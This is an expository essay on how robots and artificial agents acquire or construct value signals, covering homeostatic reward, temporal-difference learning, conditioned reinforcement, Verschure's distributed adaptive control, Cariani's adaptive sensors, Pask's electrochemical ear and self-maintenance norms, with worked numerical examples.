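Even a perfect learning-progress drive wouldn't keep a robot charged. The robot receives a reward while it is getting better at finding its charging socket. Once it can dock without mistakes, it learns nothing more from docking, so the reward disappears even though the battery will still run down.

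Homeostatic reward deals with this problem by referring to the body. In the theory that Keramati and Gutkin put forward in 2014, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings bodily variables, such as energy or temperature, closer to their set points. A simple version with one variable is:

drive = (set point − current level)²

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 2. At a level of 4, the meal reduces the drive from 36 to 16, so it is worth 20. At a level of 7, it reduces the drive from 9 to 1 and is worth 8. If the agent is already at 10, the meal takes it past the set point and is worth −4. Food is worth more to the hungrier agent because the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. If the drive were the distance itself, the meal would be worth 2 at both 4 and 7.

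This rule does not specify where the food is or how to get it, so an agent can keep the same value system when its surroundings change. On the line with the lamp and the food, it would get no reward for visiting the lamp. But the designer has to decide which variables matter, fit sensors for them and choose the set points. Homeostatic reward is therefore general across tasks but specific to a body, which is probably an advantage for a robot with a battery. Homeostatic reward also leaves a well-fed agent with nothing to do, and curiosity can help with that. Oudeyer and colleagues note that a weighted sum can combine learning progress with other rewards, although someone then has to choose the weights.

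### Agents that set their own goals

Curiosity about predictions doesn't necessarily teach an agent to control its environment. An agent could learn to forecast the tides accurately without affecting anything. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes knowledge-based drives, which concern prediction, from competence-based drives, which reward an agent for achieving goals it has generated itself. It calls agents with competence-based drives autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

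In their framework, a goal consists of a compact description, such as the coordinates where a block should end up, and a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards that result and acts as the reward function while the agent pursues the goal. For a block on a table, the description might be (30, 10), and the function might return 1 when the block is within two centimetres of that point and 0 otherwise. The agent selects a goal, tries to reach it, scores the attempt and updates a policy that takes the goal as an input. By repeating this with different goals, it builds a repertoire of skills.

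The agent also needs a way to choose among goals. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, describes computational models that estimate the probability of achieving a goal. In some, motivation is high when this probability is low, and in others when it is rising. Rewarding low probability has the same weakness as rewarding prediction error, because an impossible goal stays attractive forever. If the reward is instead the rise in probability, a goal whose success rate goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.4, and one that stays at 0% scores 0.

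An autotelic agent can acquire reward functions that nobody wrote individually, which the Crab could not do. How original they are depends on where the goal descriptions come from. If an engineer has specified that goals are block coordinates, the agent can invent new arrangements of blocks but cannot adopt the goal of making a noise with them. Colas and colleagues therefore treat learning to represent goals as a separate problem from learning to achieve them.

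A goal that suits the learner may still be of no use to anyone. A table 50 centimetres square has 2,500 positions one centimetre apart, so three blocks have about 15.6 billion arrangements, including some in which the blocks overlap. Trying them all at one per second would take nearly 500 years. An agent whose policy generalises doesn't need to practise each one, and a competence drive would steer it away from arrangements it cannot learn to make. But neither generalisation nor a competence drive would favour a stack that a person needs over one that nobody will want. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, gives the usual defence that curiosity brings no immediate advantage but builds skills that may bring one later. This is plausible for animals, whose curiosity evolved in the world where they use it. A robot's designer has to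 match the robot's curiosity to its later use by choosing its body, its surroundings and the space of possible goals.

Judging whether an agent has learned useful skills requires an outer objective. Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, build agents that have inborn likes and dislikes for simple interactions, such as moving forward or bumping into a wall, but no predefined goals. They propose to judge these agents partly by whether they get better at obtaining the interactions they like. They note that an agent with a positive value for turning would learn to spin in place. It would do very well by this criterion, so they reasonably add others, such as whether the agent adapts to new situations, though these don't measure usefulness either.

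General drives can therefore remove much of the need to write a separate value for every task, but the agent keeps the standard of evaluation it started with. AIBO's interest can move from one toy to another, and an autotelic agent can take up goals it has never had before. The rule that makes a toy or a goal interesting doesn't change. This also limits what the agent can learn to value from experience. Darwin VII could come to value a tone because the tone accompanied a good taste. An agent driven only by learning progress would lose interest in the same tone as soon as it had learned to predict it, however reliably the tone came with food.

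## How can an agent acquire new value signals from the ones it was given?

Darwin VII could come to value a tone through what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement, in which an event that predicts reward comes to act as a reward itself. Dog trainers rely on this when they sound a clicker just before each treat. Food is a primary reward because it meets a bodily need directly, while the click is a secondary reward because the dog has learned that food follows it.

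A dog that salivates at a bell has learned that food is coming, but the bell may not reward anything the dog does. The bell is a conditioned reinforcer only if it strengthens some other behaviour. There is better evidence of conditioned reinforcement when a rat learns to press a lever that produces only a tone that used to precede food.

Conditioned reinforcement also helps the agent on the line of positions from 0 to 20, where the general value signal came only at the food. Once the agent has eaten at 20, position 19 predicts food. Arriving at 19 can then reward the step from 18, and on a later trip arriving at 18 can reward the step from 17. The agent gradually builds step-by-step guidance like the lamp's, without needing a designer who knows where the food is. If the agent walks straight to the food on every trip, value spreads back by one position per trip and reaches the start on the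 twentieth.

### The temporal-difference rule

The standard mathematical account of this process is temporal-difference learning, which computer scientists including Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to the next state s′, it corrects V(s), its value function's estimate for s:

V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward received during the move, g is the discount factor, and a is the learning rate. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. It compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the estimate for the next state. The agent can therefore learn before the final outcome.

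Suppose a robot hears a tone, then sees a light, and then receives food worth 1, which ends the trial. Its value estimates for the tone and the light both start at 0, a is 0.5 and g is 1. The robot updates the tone's estimate first, because the tone comes first.

On the first trial, the tone's value stays at 0 because the light that follows it has no value yet. The light's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the second trial, the light starts with a value of 0.5, so the tone's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.5 − 0] = 0.25, and the light's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × [1 + 0 − 0.5] = 0.75. After the third trial, the light's value is 0.875 and the tone's is 0.5.

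The prediction error acts as the value signal. On the second trial, the change from tone to light produces an error of 0.5 although no food has arrived. If the robot had just turned its head, this error would strengthen the turn, as a small piece of food would. Meanwhile, the error when the food arrives shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. After many trials, both cues are worth almost 1, and the food produces hardly any error because the robot expects it. If the tone comes at unpredictable moments, nearly all of the value signal occurs when the tone sounds.

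Neurons that release dopamine briefly become less active when a predicted reward, or even a predicted cue for reward, fails to arrive (Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre, 2013). The rule likewise gives a negative error when a predicted cue is missing. If a fully trained robot hears the tone but the light and the food never come, the error at the moment of the missing light is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. This match is one of the main reasons neuroscientists take the rule seriously as a description of brains.

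### When the reward stops

Suppose the food stops coming after the third trial, but the tone and the light continue. The table gives the two estimates after each trial.

| Trial | Food | Tone (earlier cue) | Light (nearer cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.391 | 0.109 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.055 |

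The light loses half its value on every trial without food. The tone's value rises on the fourth trial, because the robot updates it from the light's old value before discovering that there is no food. After the fifth trial, it is still above 0.5, its value before the fourth. An acquired value can therefore keep growing for a while after the reward that caused it has gone.

But these learned values don't last. After n trials without food, the light is worth 0.875/2ⁿ and the tone is worth (0.5 + 0.875n)/2ⁿ, which is less than 0.01 after ten trials.

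### A value system with plastic inputs

Rohde and Di Paolo describe the typical value system as a separate part that is not supposed to adapt, at least not through its own evaluations. The 1994 model by Friston and colleagues is an exception, because it let value signals change the connections into the value system.

In the unreviewed preprint *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, Wu lists the model's parts, which Friston's group named after brain regions. The model has one area for sight and another for hearing. The superior colliculus part moves the eyes, and the lateral hypothalamus part produces the innate value signals. Information about value comes together in the part named after the central nucleus of the amygdala. A diffuse value system broadcasts to the network and controls how much the network's synapses change.

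The broadcast changes the connections from sight and hearing to the superior colliculus, so the model learns where to look. It also changes the connection from the visual area to the amygdala. At first, only the innate signal can activate the value system. But when a sight repeatedly occurs with that signal, the visual connection strengthens until the sight can activate the value system without the signal.

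In the first task, the model used value signals to learn foveation, which means moving the eyes so that a stimulus falls on the centre of the retina. Friston's group then compared the complete model with one in which they had cut the connection from the visual area to the amygdala. The damaged model still learned, as Wu emphasises, because the innate signal could still train its eye movements. Acquired value made the complete model learn faster, probably because the sight of a promising stimulus could act as a reward before the innate signal arrived.

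The second task is stronger evidence that the new signals could drive learning on their own. It used second-order conditioning, in which a cue that has already acquired value gives value to another cue. The model learned to discriminate between sounds without any direct positive reinforcement, and even with slight negative reinforcement. A model that could learn only from its innate signal would not have learned to prefer one of these sounds. The value system's responses also transferred from one sense to another, and individual units came to respond more strongly to valuable cues.

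An agent can learn to like something that now leads to a slightly bad outcome, as long as its older estimates are out of date. Learning in spite of slight punishment therefore doesn't necessarily show that acquired value has become independent of innate value. In the temporal-difference example, suppose that a mild punishment worth −0.1 replaces the food after the third trial. On the next trial, the light's value falls, but the tone's value still rises from 0.5 to 0.688 because the light is worth 0.875 when it follows the tone. If the punishment continues, both values eventually settle at −0.1.

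### Value signals in a robot's own surroundings

In a simulation, the experimenter decides which cue comes before which reward, but a robot that moves around has some influence over this. Sporns and Alexander (2002), in *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot*, gave a robot a value system based on the anatomy and physiology of the brain's dopamine and noradrenaline systems. The value system's output changed synapses across much of the robot's neural network.

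During training with rewards, the system learned to produce sustained signals that represented predictions and brief signals that represented prediction errors. When an expected reward was late or missing, it produced a negative signal exactly when the reward was due. Extending the two-cue example shows how a temporal-difference learner can do this. If the delay between tone and food consists of several short steps, each with its own estimate, food that arrives one step late causes an error of −1 at the usual moment and +1 a step later.

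Sporns and Alexander modelled the robot's value system on dopamine neurons, so it is not very surprising that its signals resembled those of such neurons. Their tests in different environments are more informative, because the value system itself developed differently depending on the robot's surroundings. In a simulation with both rewards and unpleasant stimuli, the model also learned to approach some cues and avoid others. The design therefore fixes in advance a set of innate signals and a way of learning from them, but the values it acquires can differ between environments.

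A blog post, *embedded neuromodulation* (2007), describes experiments by Sporns and colleagues in which a robot changed its own surroundings. A small Khepera robot moved among red objects and received a reward, which stood for the taste of food, when it gripped one and felt it with a touch sensor. The value signal altered the connections between the robot's sensors and motors, as well as the value system itself. At first the objects were spread fairly evenly, so the rewards came at regular intervals. As the robot moved the objects around, they collected in clusters. It then went for some time without reward and suddenly received many in quick succession.

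The robot had built the clusters without being told to, and they changed what a red object predicted even though the experimenters had not altered its learning rates. Suppose each object is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 per step, and the objects in a cluster of five are two steps apart. A robot that reaches the first object in the cluster can expect 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53 + 0.43, or about 3.43, while one that reaches a lone object can expect only 1. The innate reward for touching an object is the same in both cases, but the acquired value is more than three times as large in the cluster.

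The roboticists observed that clusters seemed to attract the robot and restrict its routes. They suggested that persistent reward-seeking in addiction might arise partly from a reshaped environment combined with lasting synaptic change. They presented this as a hypothesis for later experiments, and a robot that collects red objects is only weak evidence about human addiction.

### Verschure's distributed adaptive control

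The roboticist Paul Verschure studied a related loop between behaviour and learning. In 1992 he, Ben Kröse and Pfeifer introduced distributed adaptive control (DAC), a design for robots that learn by conditioning. Researchers often cite DAC as an example of learning guided by value, but it is easy to credit it with more than Verschure and his colleagues claimed.

The original design starts with reflexes that the designer wires in, together with the sensors that trigger them. A robot that hits an obstacle backs away and turns, and one that detects a target turns towards it. The robot also has sensors that work at a distance, which initially don't affect its movements. When it hits a wall, the distance sensors are also active, and Hebbian learning strengthens their connections to the avoidance reflex. After enough collisions, the robot turns when it senses a wall ahead, before it hits anything.

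Here the robot learns a new trigger for an old response. The distance reading has become "bad" in the loose sense that it substitutes for the collision, but it has only been shown to trigger the reflex. It would count as a conditioned punishment, by the test of the rat and the lever, only if the robot learned another behaviour to get rid of it. DAC's learning is therefore closer to that of Pavlov's salivating dogs than to that of a dog that learns tricks for a click.

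*Multilevel analysis of classical conditioning in a behaving real world artifact* (Verschure, Wray, Sporns, Tononi and Edelman, 1995) studied conditioning in a physical robot. Classical conditioning is learning which events signal others, so some event must already matter to the robot for a new cue to signal. *Distributed Adaptive Control* (Verschure, 1998) places Verschure's research in the tradition of Edward Thorndike, who in 1898 put hungry cats in boxes with food outside. The cats already valued food and had to learn how to escape by manipulating something in the box.

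Later versions of DAC have three layers. The reactive layer contains the reflexes. The adaptive layer learns to classify what the sensors detect and connects the results to actions. The contextual layer stores sequences of perceptions and actions so that the robot can reuse those that worked well. Researchers who work with DAC say that it acquires internal representations without explicitly predefined knowledge of the world. This reasonably describes the adaptive and contextual layers, but the reactive layer contains a good deal of predefined knowledge, such as that the robot should avoid collisions.

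In *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots*, Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas (2003) used DAC to control a foraging robot and found that its behaviour and perception affect each other through the environment. As the robot learns, its movements become more regular, so it sees some things more often than others. Its perceptual system adapts to this biased sample and comes to suit the robot's habits, which makes those habits more stable. It is very hard to measure an animal's behaviour and neural activity in enough detail to see how each affects the other, but a robot's designers can record everything.

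A robot that has learned to follow walls sees many walls and few open spaces. Because its perception is trained on the places it visits, it becomes good at telling walls apart but remains poor at recognising what lies in the middle of a room. This changes what the robot can learn to value, even though its value system stays the same, because a cue can acquire value only if the robot can distinguish it from other cues.

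The claim in this work is about perception and behaviour, and it doesn't require new reward signals. Verschure's later theory fits this reading. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) says that an animal has to work out what it needs and why, where and when it can obtain this, and how to get it, and maps these problems onto DAC. An animal may have to determine which of its needs is most urgent, but it already has those needs and mostly has to find out how to satisfy them. DAC is thus good evidence that a robot can develop its categories and habits as it goes along, but not that it can develop its own standards of reward.

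### Learning one value function from another

Temporal-difference learning builds a value function one step at a time, which is difficult when states vary continuously and no two are exactly alike. In 2018 a group of roboticists tried to avoid this problem by having an educational robot called Robobo learn in two stages.

In the first stage, the robot finds fairly simple regions in which it can follow rising utility towards its goal. It reaches the goal reliably this way, but not always efficiently, and it records the paths it takes. In the second stage, the roboticists use these records to train a neural network, which becomes the new value function. The method borrows the term "re-description" from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who used it for her proposal that children repeatedly convert existing skills into more general and flexible forms.

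On the line, a crude first value function might be "the smell of food is getting stronger", which would bring the agent to the food from anywhere within range of the smell. The agent could then train a network on the positions it passed through, and the network might also give sensible values to positions the agent had never visited. In a simple experiment, this two-stage method could generalise better than learning the value function directly. One simple experiment can't show how well the method would work on harder tasks, and a network that learns from roundabout paths may have to unlearn some of them.

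Re-description changes the form of an acquired value and may change how widely it applies, but the goal stays the same. If the goal lost its worth, the new network would be as out of date as the simple regions it came from.

### Does acquired value only predict innate value?

This leads to the main objection to calling any of these signals new. Once temporal-difference learning has settled, each estimate equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. One can replace that second estimate in the same way, and then the one after it, and so on. What remains is a sum of innate rewards:

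V(s) = average of r₁ + gr₂ + g²r₃ + …

The tone and the light aren't in the sum, so they add nothing to it. On this view, an acquired value is only a forecast of innate value, so it should decay when the food stops and the forecast proves wrong. Similarly, people will work hard for banknotes, but most would stop if they learned that no shop or bank would accept the notes again.

The objection seems right about the mathematics, but "only" is misleading. The agent acts on its forecasts, and it may go for long periods without innate signals. Its forecasts also respond to features of the world that the designer never thought of, as when a robot comes to seek out clusters it has made. The formula describes settled estimates, but an agent with a short life or in a changing world may spend most of its time acting on estimates that are still shifting.

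Evidence that secondary rewards persist after the primary reward is gone could strengthen the reply. But some of the possible causes of persistence are compatible with the forecasting view.

One reason a learned value can persist without reward is slow learning. With a learning rate of 0.5, the light kept half its value after one unrewarded trial. With a rate of 0.01, it would keep about 37% after a hundred such trials. An observer who stopped watching after fifty might conclude that the light had become valuable for its own sake.

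Another cause is that the agent has never tested the forecast. Suppose that, after the third trial in the example, someone shows the robot the light many times without the tone or food. The light's value falls to about 0, but the tone keeps its stored value of 0.5 because the robot updates that value only when it hears the tone. For the moment, the tone could still reward a new action, although it predicts a light that is now worthless. This persistence is real, but it would begin to disappear the next time the tone sounded. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats. After one cue has made a second cue frightening, removing the fear of the first often leaves the fear of the second largely intact.

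Avoidance can preserve an acquired dislike indefinitely. A robot that was once hurt by a red object and now never approaches one won't discover that red objects have become harmless, whereas a robot that still seeks an object that used to bring food will soon find that it no longer does. Acquired dislikes should therefore tend to outlast acquired likes, even when both were accurate at first.

Wu argues that acquired value can sustain and even deepen itself. In Wu's thought experiment, two creatures live among food and dangerous red objects. Only the first has a connection from sight to the amygdala. It feels threatened when it sees red, turns away, and feels relief as the threat recedes. According to Wu, this relief strengthens both the turning away and the visual connections that identified red as a threat, so the creature's aversion grows even though it hardly ever touches a red object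 again. The second creature's aversion fades unless it keeps colliding with red objects.

Only half of this follows from the temporal-difference rule. If the sight of red is worth −1 and turning away leads to a state worth 0, the prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1, which strengthens the tendency to turn away. But the same error raises the value of red from −1 to −0.5 when the learning rate is 0.5, so red becomes less threatening each time the creature escapes it. Wu's conclusion depends on a different rule, in which relief confirms the threat, and a thought experiment can't show which rule animals use.

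There is some evidence that brains keep long records of past reward. Griggs, Amita and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Neurons in the Superior Colliculus Discriminate Many Objects*, trained three monkeys and studied the superior colliculus, a brain structure that turns an animal towards things it sees. Visual neurons there distinguished many objects by their "historical values", the rewards that had gone with them in the past. These responses could help to explain why an animal looks first at things that used to be rewarding, but they don't show that the objects have become rewards in their own right. To show that, an experiment would have to find that the monkeys learn a new action just to see one of the objects, and keep doing it after many sightings without any reward.

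It would be easy to build a robot that passed such a test. The simple rule for value-dependent learning changes a connection's weight by the product of the learning rate, the input activity, the output activity and the value signal. For example, the rule could apply to the connection from the light to the value system, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial weight of 0.5. When the light comes on without food, its activity of 1 drives the value system to 0.5, so the output activity and the value signal are both 0.5. The weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Because the light itself triggers the value signal that strengthens its connection, the weight grows each time the light appears. After eleven appearances without food, it has risen from 0.5 to 1.03.

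This acquired value no longer depends on innate value, but few designers would consider that an achievement. The robot would come to value a light because it had valued it before. The prediction error prevents this by subtracting what the agent already expected, which keeps acquired values tied to the rewards they came from. An engineer who wants values that can become independent of those rewards would have to loosen that tie without letting every accidental preference reinforce itself. Even then, the robot could value only what its sensors can register. The theorist Peter Cariani asks for devices that also have some freedom from their designers in choosing what they can detect and distinguish.

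## Can an agent construct criteria of evaluation that its designer did not supply?

Cariani (1998) argues that a machine can gain a degree of what he calls epistemic autonomy by changing its own sensors, so that it no longer depends on its designer to foresee which features of the world will matter. New sensors would give the machine more things it could come to value, but it might still judge them by its old standard.

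### Cariani's classification of devices

Cariani divides an agent's work into sensing, acting, and a coordinating process that chooses actions based on what the agent senses. Sensors determine which distinctions the agent can draw, and effectors, such as wheels and grippers, determine its basic actions. He classifies devices by which of these parts can change in response to an evaluation of past performance.

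| What adapts | What experience can improve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | A thermostat with fixed settings |
| The mapping from perception to action | Which response follows which reading | Darwin VII |
| The sensors and effectors | Which distinctions and actions are available | A device that grows a new sensor |
| All the hardware | Any part of the body or circuitry | A lineage of animals under natural selection |

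Most learning machines belong in the second row. Darwin VII, for example, learned to associate stripes and tones with tastes, but its camera and microphones stayed as the engineers had built them.

Fixed sensors set a limit that no program can overcome. Suppose a robot sorts berries by brightness and diameter, and a ripe red berry and an unripe green one both measure 0.6 and 12 millimetres. If the robot's earlier readings were also the same, the two berries put it in the same internal state, so any program must treat them alike. If six in ten berries with this reading are ripe, the robot does best by calling them all ripe, and it will be wrong about 40% of them however long it computes. A red filter over the camera might change the brightness readings to 0.5 for the ripe berry and 0.1 for the unripe one, and then a very simple program could sort them.

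This limit applies only when the information is missing. Cariani's own illustration is a milder case, in which no straight line separates the As from the Bs on a graph of two features. Adding a third feature, whether the letter is plain or outlined, makes them easy to separate. A more powerful program might have separated them with the original two features by drawing a curved boundary. Poor performance therefore does not prove that a robot needs a new sensor.

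Cariani describes several ways to obtain new distinctions. A person can put a device between the world and an existing sense, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks. An agent can also poke an object and watch how it moves, which gives it information it could not get by looking alone. Nolfi's wheeled robot did something similar when it moved back and forth in front of the cylinder. The immune system goes further and makes new molecular sensors by producing many antibodies, multiplying those that bind well to an invader, and varying them slightly. Groups of neurons might also become sensitive to patterns of activity already present in the brain that had no effect on behaviour.

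Cariani (2009) claims in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* that computation alone can produce new combinations of existing symbols but no new basic symbols. A program can gain new basic symbols only through contact with something outside its symbols, such as a person, the physical world, or continuous physical processes inside the machine. He counts a device as having created something new if an observer has to add a category to their model to keep predicting the device. An observer who had modelled every atom from the start would never need to add one, so this kind of novelty depends partly on how much the observer already knows.

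### Pask's ear and the evolved radio

In the late 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built a device that grew its own sensors (*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*). He put platinum electrodes in a solution of metal salts and passed a current between them, which made fine metal threads grow through the liquid. Acid in the solution dissolved the threads, so a thread lasted only if enough current kept flowing. Each thread also changed the current's path, which affected where others could grow.

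Pask trained the device by controlling its supply of current. Sounds in the room shook the liquid and the threads, which slightly changed their electrical behaviour. When the device responded to a sound, Pask gave it more current, which allowed the responsive structures to grow. After about half a day it could detect sound, and it went on to distinguish a tone of about 50 Hz from one of about 100 Hz. Pask had not given the device a microphone, and Cariani (1995) emphasises in *To Grow An Ear* that it developed this ability from scratch.

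*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) compares Pask's device with a circuit now known as the evolved radio. Bird and Layzell had been trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. A computer set the switches that connected a group of real transistors, scored the output, and bred new settings from the best circuits. One circuit scored highly without generating the signal itself. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, then amplified them.

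According to Bird and colleagues, these results were possible only because the builders relaxed many of the usual engineering constraints. An engineer would normally shield a circuit from interference, which makes it more reliable but also prevents it from using the interference as a source of information.

The designers of both devices chose what counted as success. Pask rewarded responses to sound with more current, while Bird and Layzell gave higher scores for a regular signal. The radio is the more striking case because nobody had wanted the circuit to sense anything, yet it came to pick up radio waves only because doing so raised its score. If Bird and Layzell had subtracted points for picking up radio waves, selection would have removed the aerial as readily as it had produced it.

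Pask and the management theorist Stafford Beer hoped to replace factory managers with such systems. In the scheme Metanexus describes, a human manager would watch the system and reinforce the moves they approved of, until it performed well enough for the manager to leave. The system would then run the factory alone, but with habits that the manager's approval had selected.

### What Cariani says about goals

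Cariani writes that Pask's devices found their own "relevance criteria", by which he means the features that are relevant to some task. A robot that discovers that colour matters for sorting berries has found a relevance criterion, but it has not decided that ripe berries are better.

In his 1998 paper, Cariani argues that changes to a device can improve its performance only if they depend in some way on evaluations of past experience. Feedback from an evaluative mechanism therefore adjusts the device's structure to suit its goals. Once this feedback works, performance depends more on "the goals implicit in the system's evaluative criteria" than on the device's particular history. Cariani concludes that the device itself determines how, and how well, it achieves its goals, but he doesn't claim that it determines which goals it has.

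Cariani's other work leaves more room for new goals. His doctoral dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), borrows three terms from the theory of signs. Syntactics concerns the relations among a device's internal states, semantics concerns their relations to the world, and pragmatics concerns their use. The dissertation is mainly about semantics. In 2009 he lists "new pragmatic goals" among the things an adaptive device might create, together with new internal states, observations and actions. This extends epistemic autonomy to goals in principle. But the mechanisms he develops most fully, such as adaptive sensors and neural groups that act as internal sensors, explain how a device could make new distinctions, which are not enough to give it a new goal.

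### The regress problem

If all of a device's hardware can change, then so can the circuit that evaluates the changes. Suppose a robot's only criterion is food, and it eats ten meals and passes two lamps a day. If its criterion were lamps instead, it would eat one meal and visit twelve lamps. The switch would lower its score by nine points under the food criterion and raise it by ten under the lamp criterion, so the robot scores higher on each criterion when it adopts that criterion.

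The robot could test a new criterion against a further standard, such as how long its battery lasts. But it would then need a reason to trust that standard, and another to trust that reason. A change of criterion is an improvement only according to some criterion, so the justifications must go on forever, run in a circle, or end in a standard that the robot does not test.

The regress casts doubt on the claim that a robot has reached *better* criteria by itself. It doesn't prevent the robot's criteria from changing. A faulty wire could make a robot value lamps, even though its designer did not supply that value, and a robot that rewrote its criteria at random would produce many that its designer did not supply.

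People face a version of this problem when they try to acquire a new value. Someone who sets out to love classical music can't yet appeal to that love as a reason for the effort. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard treats such a change as primarily ethical, with physical and psychological effects, and tries to explain how a person can be its source. Similarly, complete wiring diagrams of a robot before and after a change would not show whether its new value was worth having.

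### Survival and mutual adjustment

One way to stop the regress is to make survival the final criterion. According to *Syntactic Autonomy*, an essay on self-organising systems, selection acts on the effects of an agent's internal states on its environment, not on the states themselves. A robot may mark lamps as good in its memory, but if it ignores its energy source and its battery runs down, that mark is lost with the robot. No one has to decide whether survival is a good criterion, because selection removes the agents that fail to meet it.

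But survival is too slow a signal to guide learning within a lifetime. The agent also needs an earlier sign of danger, such as a falling charge, and something must have equipped it to treat that sign as bad. Survival also doesn't distinguish between criteria that keep an agent alive equally well. A robot that stays charged and collects red objects survives as long as one that stays charged and collects blue ones. And people usually decide which robots continue to run, so the final criterion may be whether the owner is satisfied.

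An agent could also use its existing criteria to revise one another, treating none as final. For example, a robot might value charge, safety and exploration, and its idea of safety might include staying out of dark places. If its charging socket is in a dark corner, that rule conflicts with both charging and exploration, so the robot could relax it to cover only dark places whose floor it has not checked. The robot would then have a rule that its designer did not write, and it would not have needed a master criterion to produce it.

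*Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* (Barandiaran, 2004) quotes the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who writes that the evaluations of a brain's parts are all conditional, "each depending on the others", and asks how neurons could then become coordinated so that the behaviour of the whole improves. Ashby's homeostat, a machine he built in the late 1940s, illustrates one possibility. It had four connected units, each with a needle that the other units could move. When a needle went beyond its limits, its unit switched to a new random setting, and this continued until the units reached settings that kept every needle in range. No unit contained a description of the final arrangement, but Ashby had chosen the limits.

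A rule for settling conflicts between goals tends to reintroduce a fixed criterion. The forum post *Creating Complex Goals* gives the example of an infant who wants to explore when held and wants the parent when put down. Switching between the two never satisfies either need for long, so the infant might form a combined goal, such as exploring within sight of the parent. The post says the infant looks for such a goal because conflict is unpleasant and does not help survival. Comfort and survival are then the standards for judging the new goal. If the only standard were the absence of conflict, the robot with the dark socket could meet it by ceasing to care about its charge.

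### Norms from self-maintenance

Some philosophers and roboticists think that an agent's own organisation can supply the final standard. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines an autonomous system as a set of processes that together generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process depends on at least one other in the set and would tend to run down without the whole. In a simple chemical cycle, for example, substance A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A. The cycle itself determines which reactions belong to it. Living cells also build the membrane that separates them from their surroundings.

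A bacterium has to keep taking in food or the processes that make it up will stop, so sugar is good for it whether or not anyone has assigned sugar a value. Barandiaran concludes that the function of a part is what it contributes to self-maintenance now, regardless of its evolutionary history. On this account, sugar would be good even for a bacterium that had formed by chance and had no ancestors. The account therefore avoids Rutkowska's complaint about Darwin III, whose values supposedly came from ancestors that never existed.

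To maintain itself, an agent has to act before its situation becomes fatal. Barandiaran gives a simple equation for an essential variable such as energy, a quantity that must stay within limits if the agent is to survive:

rate of change of energy = intake − constant loss

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of energy a minute and dies at 0. With 4 units and no food, it has four minutes left. With 3 units and an intake of 2 a minute, it has less energy but gains 1 unit a minute. Di Paolo calls an agent adaptive if it can distinguish moving toward the limit from moving away from it, and can act on that difference before it reaches the limit. An adaptive agent would treat the first situation as worse.

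The main objection is that this account describes how something persists but not why persistence is good. Defenders can answer that the bacterium's own activity determines whether it persists or falls apart, and that an agent without this norm would not exist to adopt another. This answer seems to explain how the norm works without justifying it, but it does locate the norm in the agent. Unlike a designer's score, the bacterium's need for sugar cannot change unless the bacterium itself changes.

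### Homeostatic plasticity

Homeostatic plasticity is a way for neurons to counteract extremes in their own activity. In animals, connections tend to strengthen when a neuron fires too little and weaken when it fires too much. Di Paolo used a version of this in a simulated robot that approached lights. As Barandiaran describes it, a neuron's connections stay the same while a measure of its activity lies between −2 and 2. Outside those bounds, each incoming connection changes as follows:

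weight change = learning rate × local factor × input firing rate × output firing rate

The local factor is 0 when a neuron's activity is within the bounds, negative when it is above them and positive when it is below them. If the activity rises to 3 and gives a local factor of −0.5, then with a learning rate of 0.1 and firing rates of 0.8 and 0.95, the weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.8 × 0.95 = −0.038, which reduces the neuron's input. The rule resembles value-dependent learning, but the local factor replaces the broadcast value signal. Each neuron supplies its own factor, so the robot needs no separate value system with its own input channels.

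Di Paolo evolved robots that approached lights and kept their neural activity within bounds. He then swapped their left and right light sensors, a change they had not experienced during evolution. At first the robots turned away from the lights. Their neural activity went out of bounds, which caused their neural connections to change. Some of the robots eventually approached lights again, and their connections then stabilized.

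The recovery is impressive because nothing in the robot detected that its sensors were the wrong way round. But a robot could also regain neural stability without approaching lights, for example by sitting still. Stability and approaching lights occurred together in these robots because evolution had selected the ones that did both. Di Paolo had also set the bounds of stability in advance.

In a master's dissertation supervised by Di Paolo, Barandiaran applied the idea to a simulated agent that had to keep its energy above zero. The agent could smell food from a distance and taste it, but the same food could switch between nourishing and poisonous from one trial to the next, or even within a trial. In the evolved agents, connections changed when an agent had an important encounter, and these changes determined which strategy it followed afterwards.

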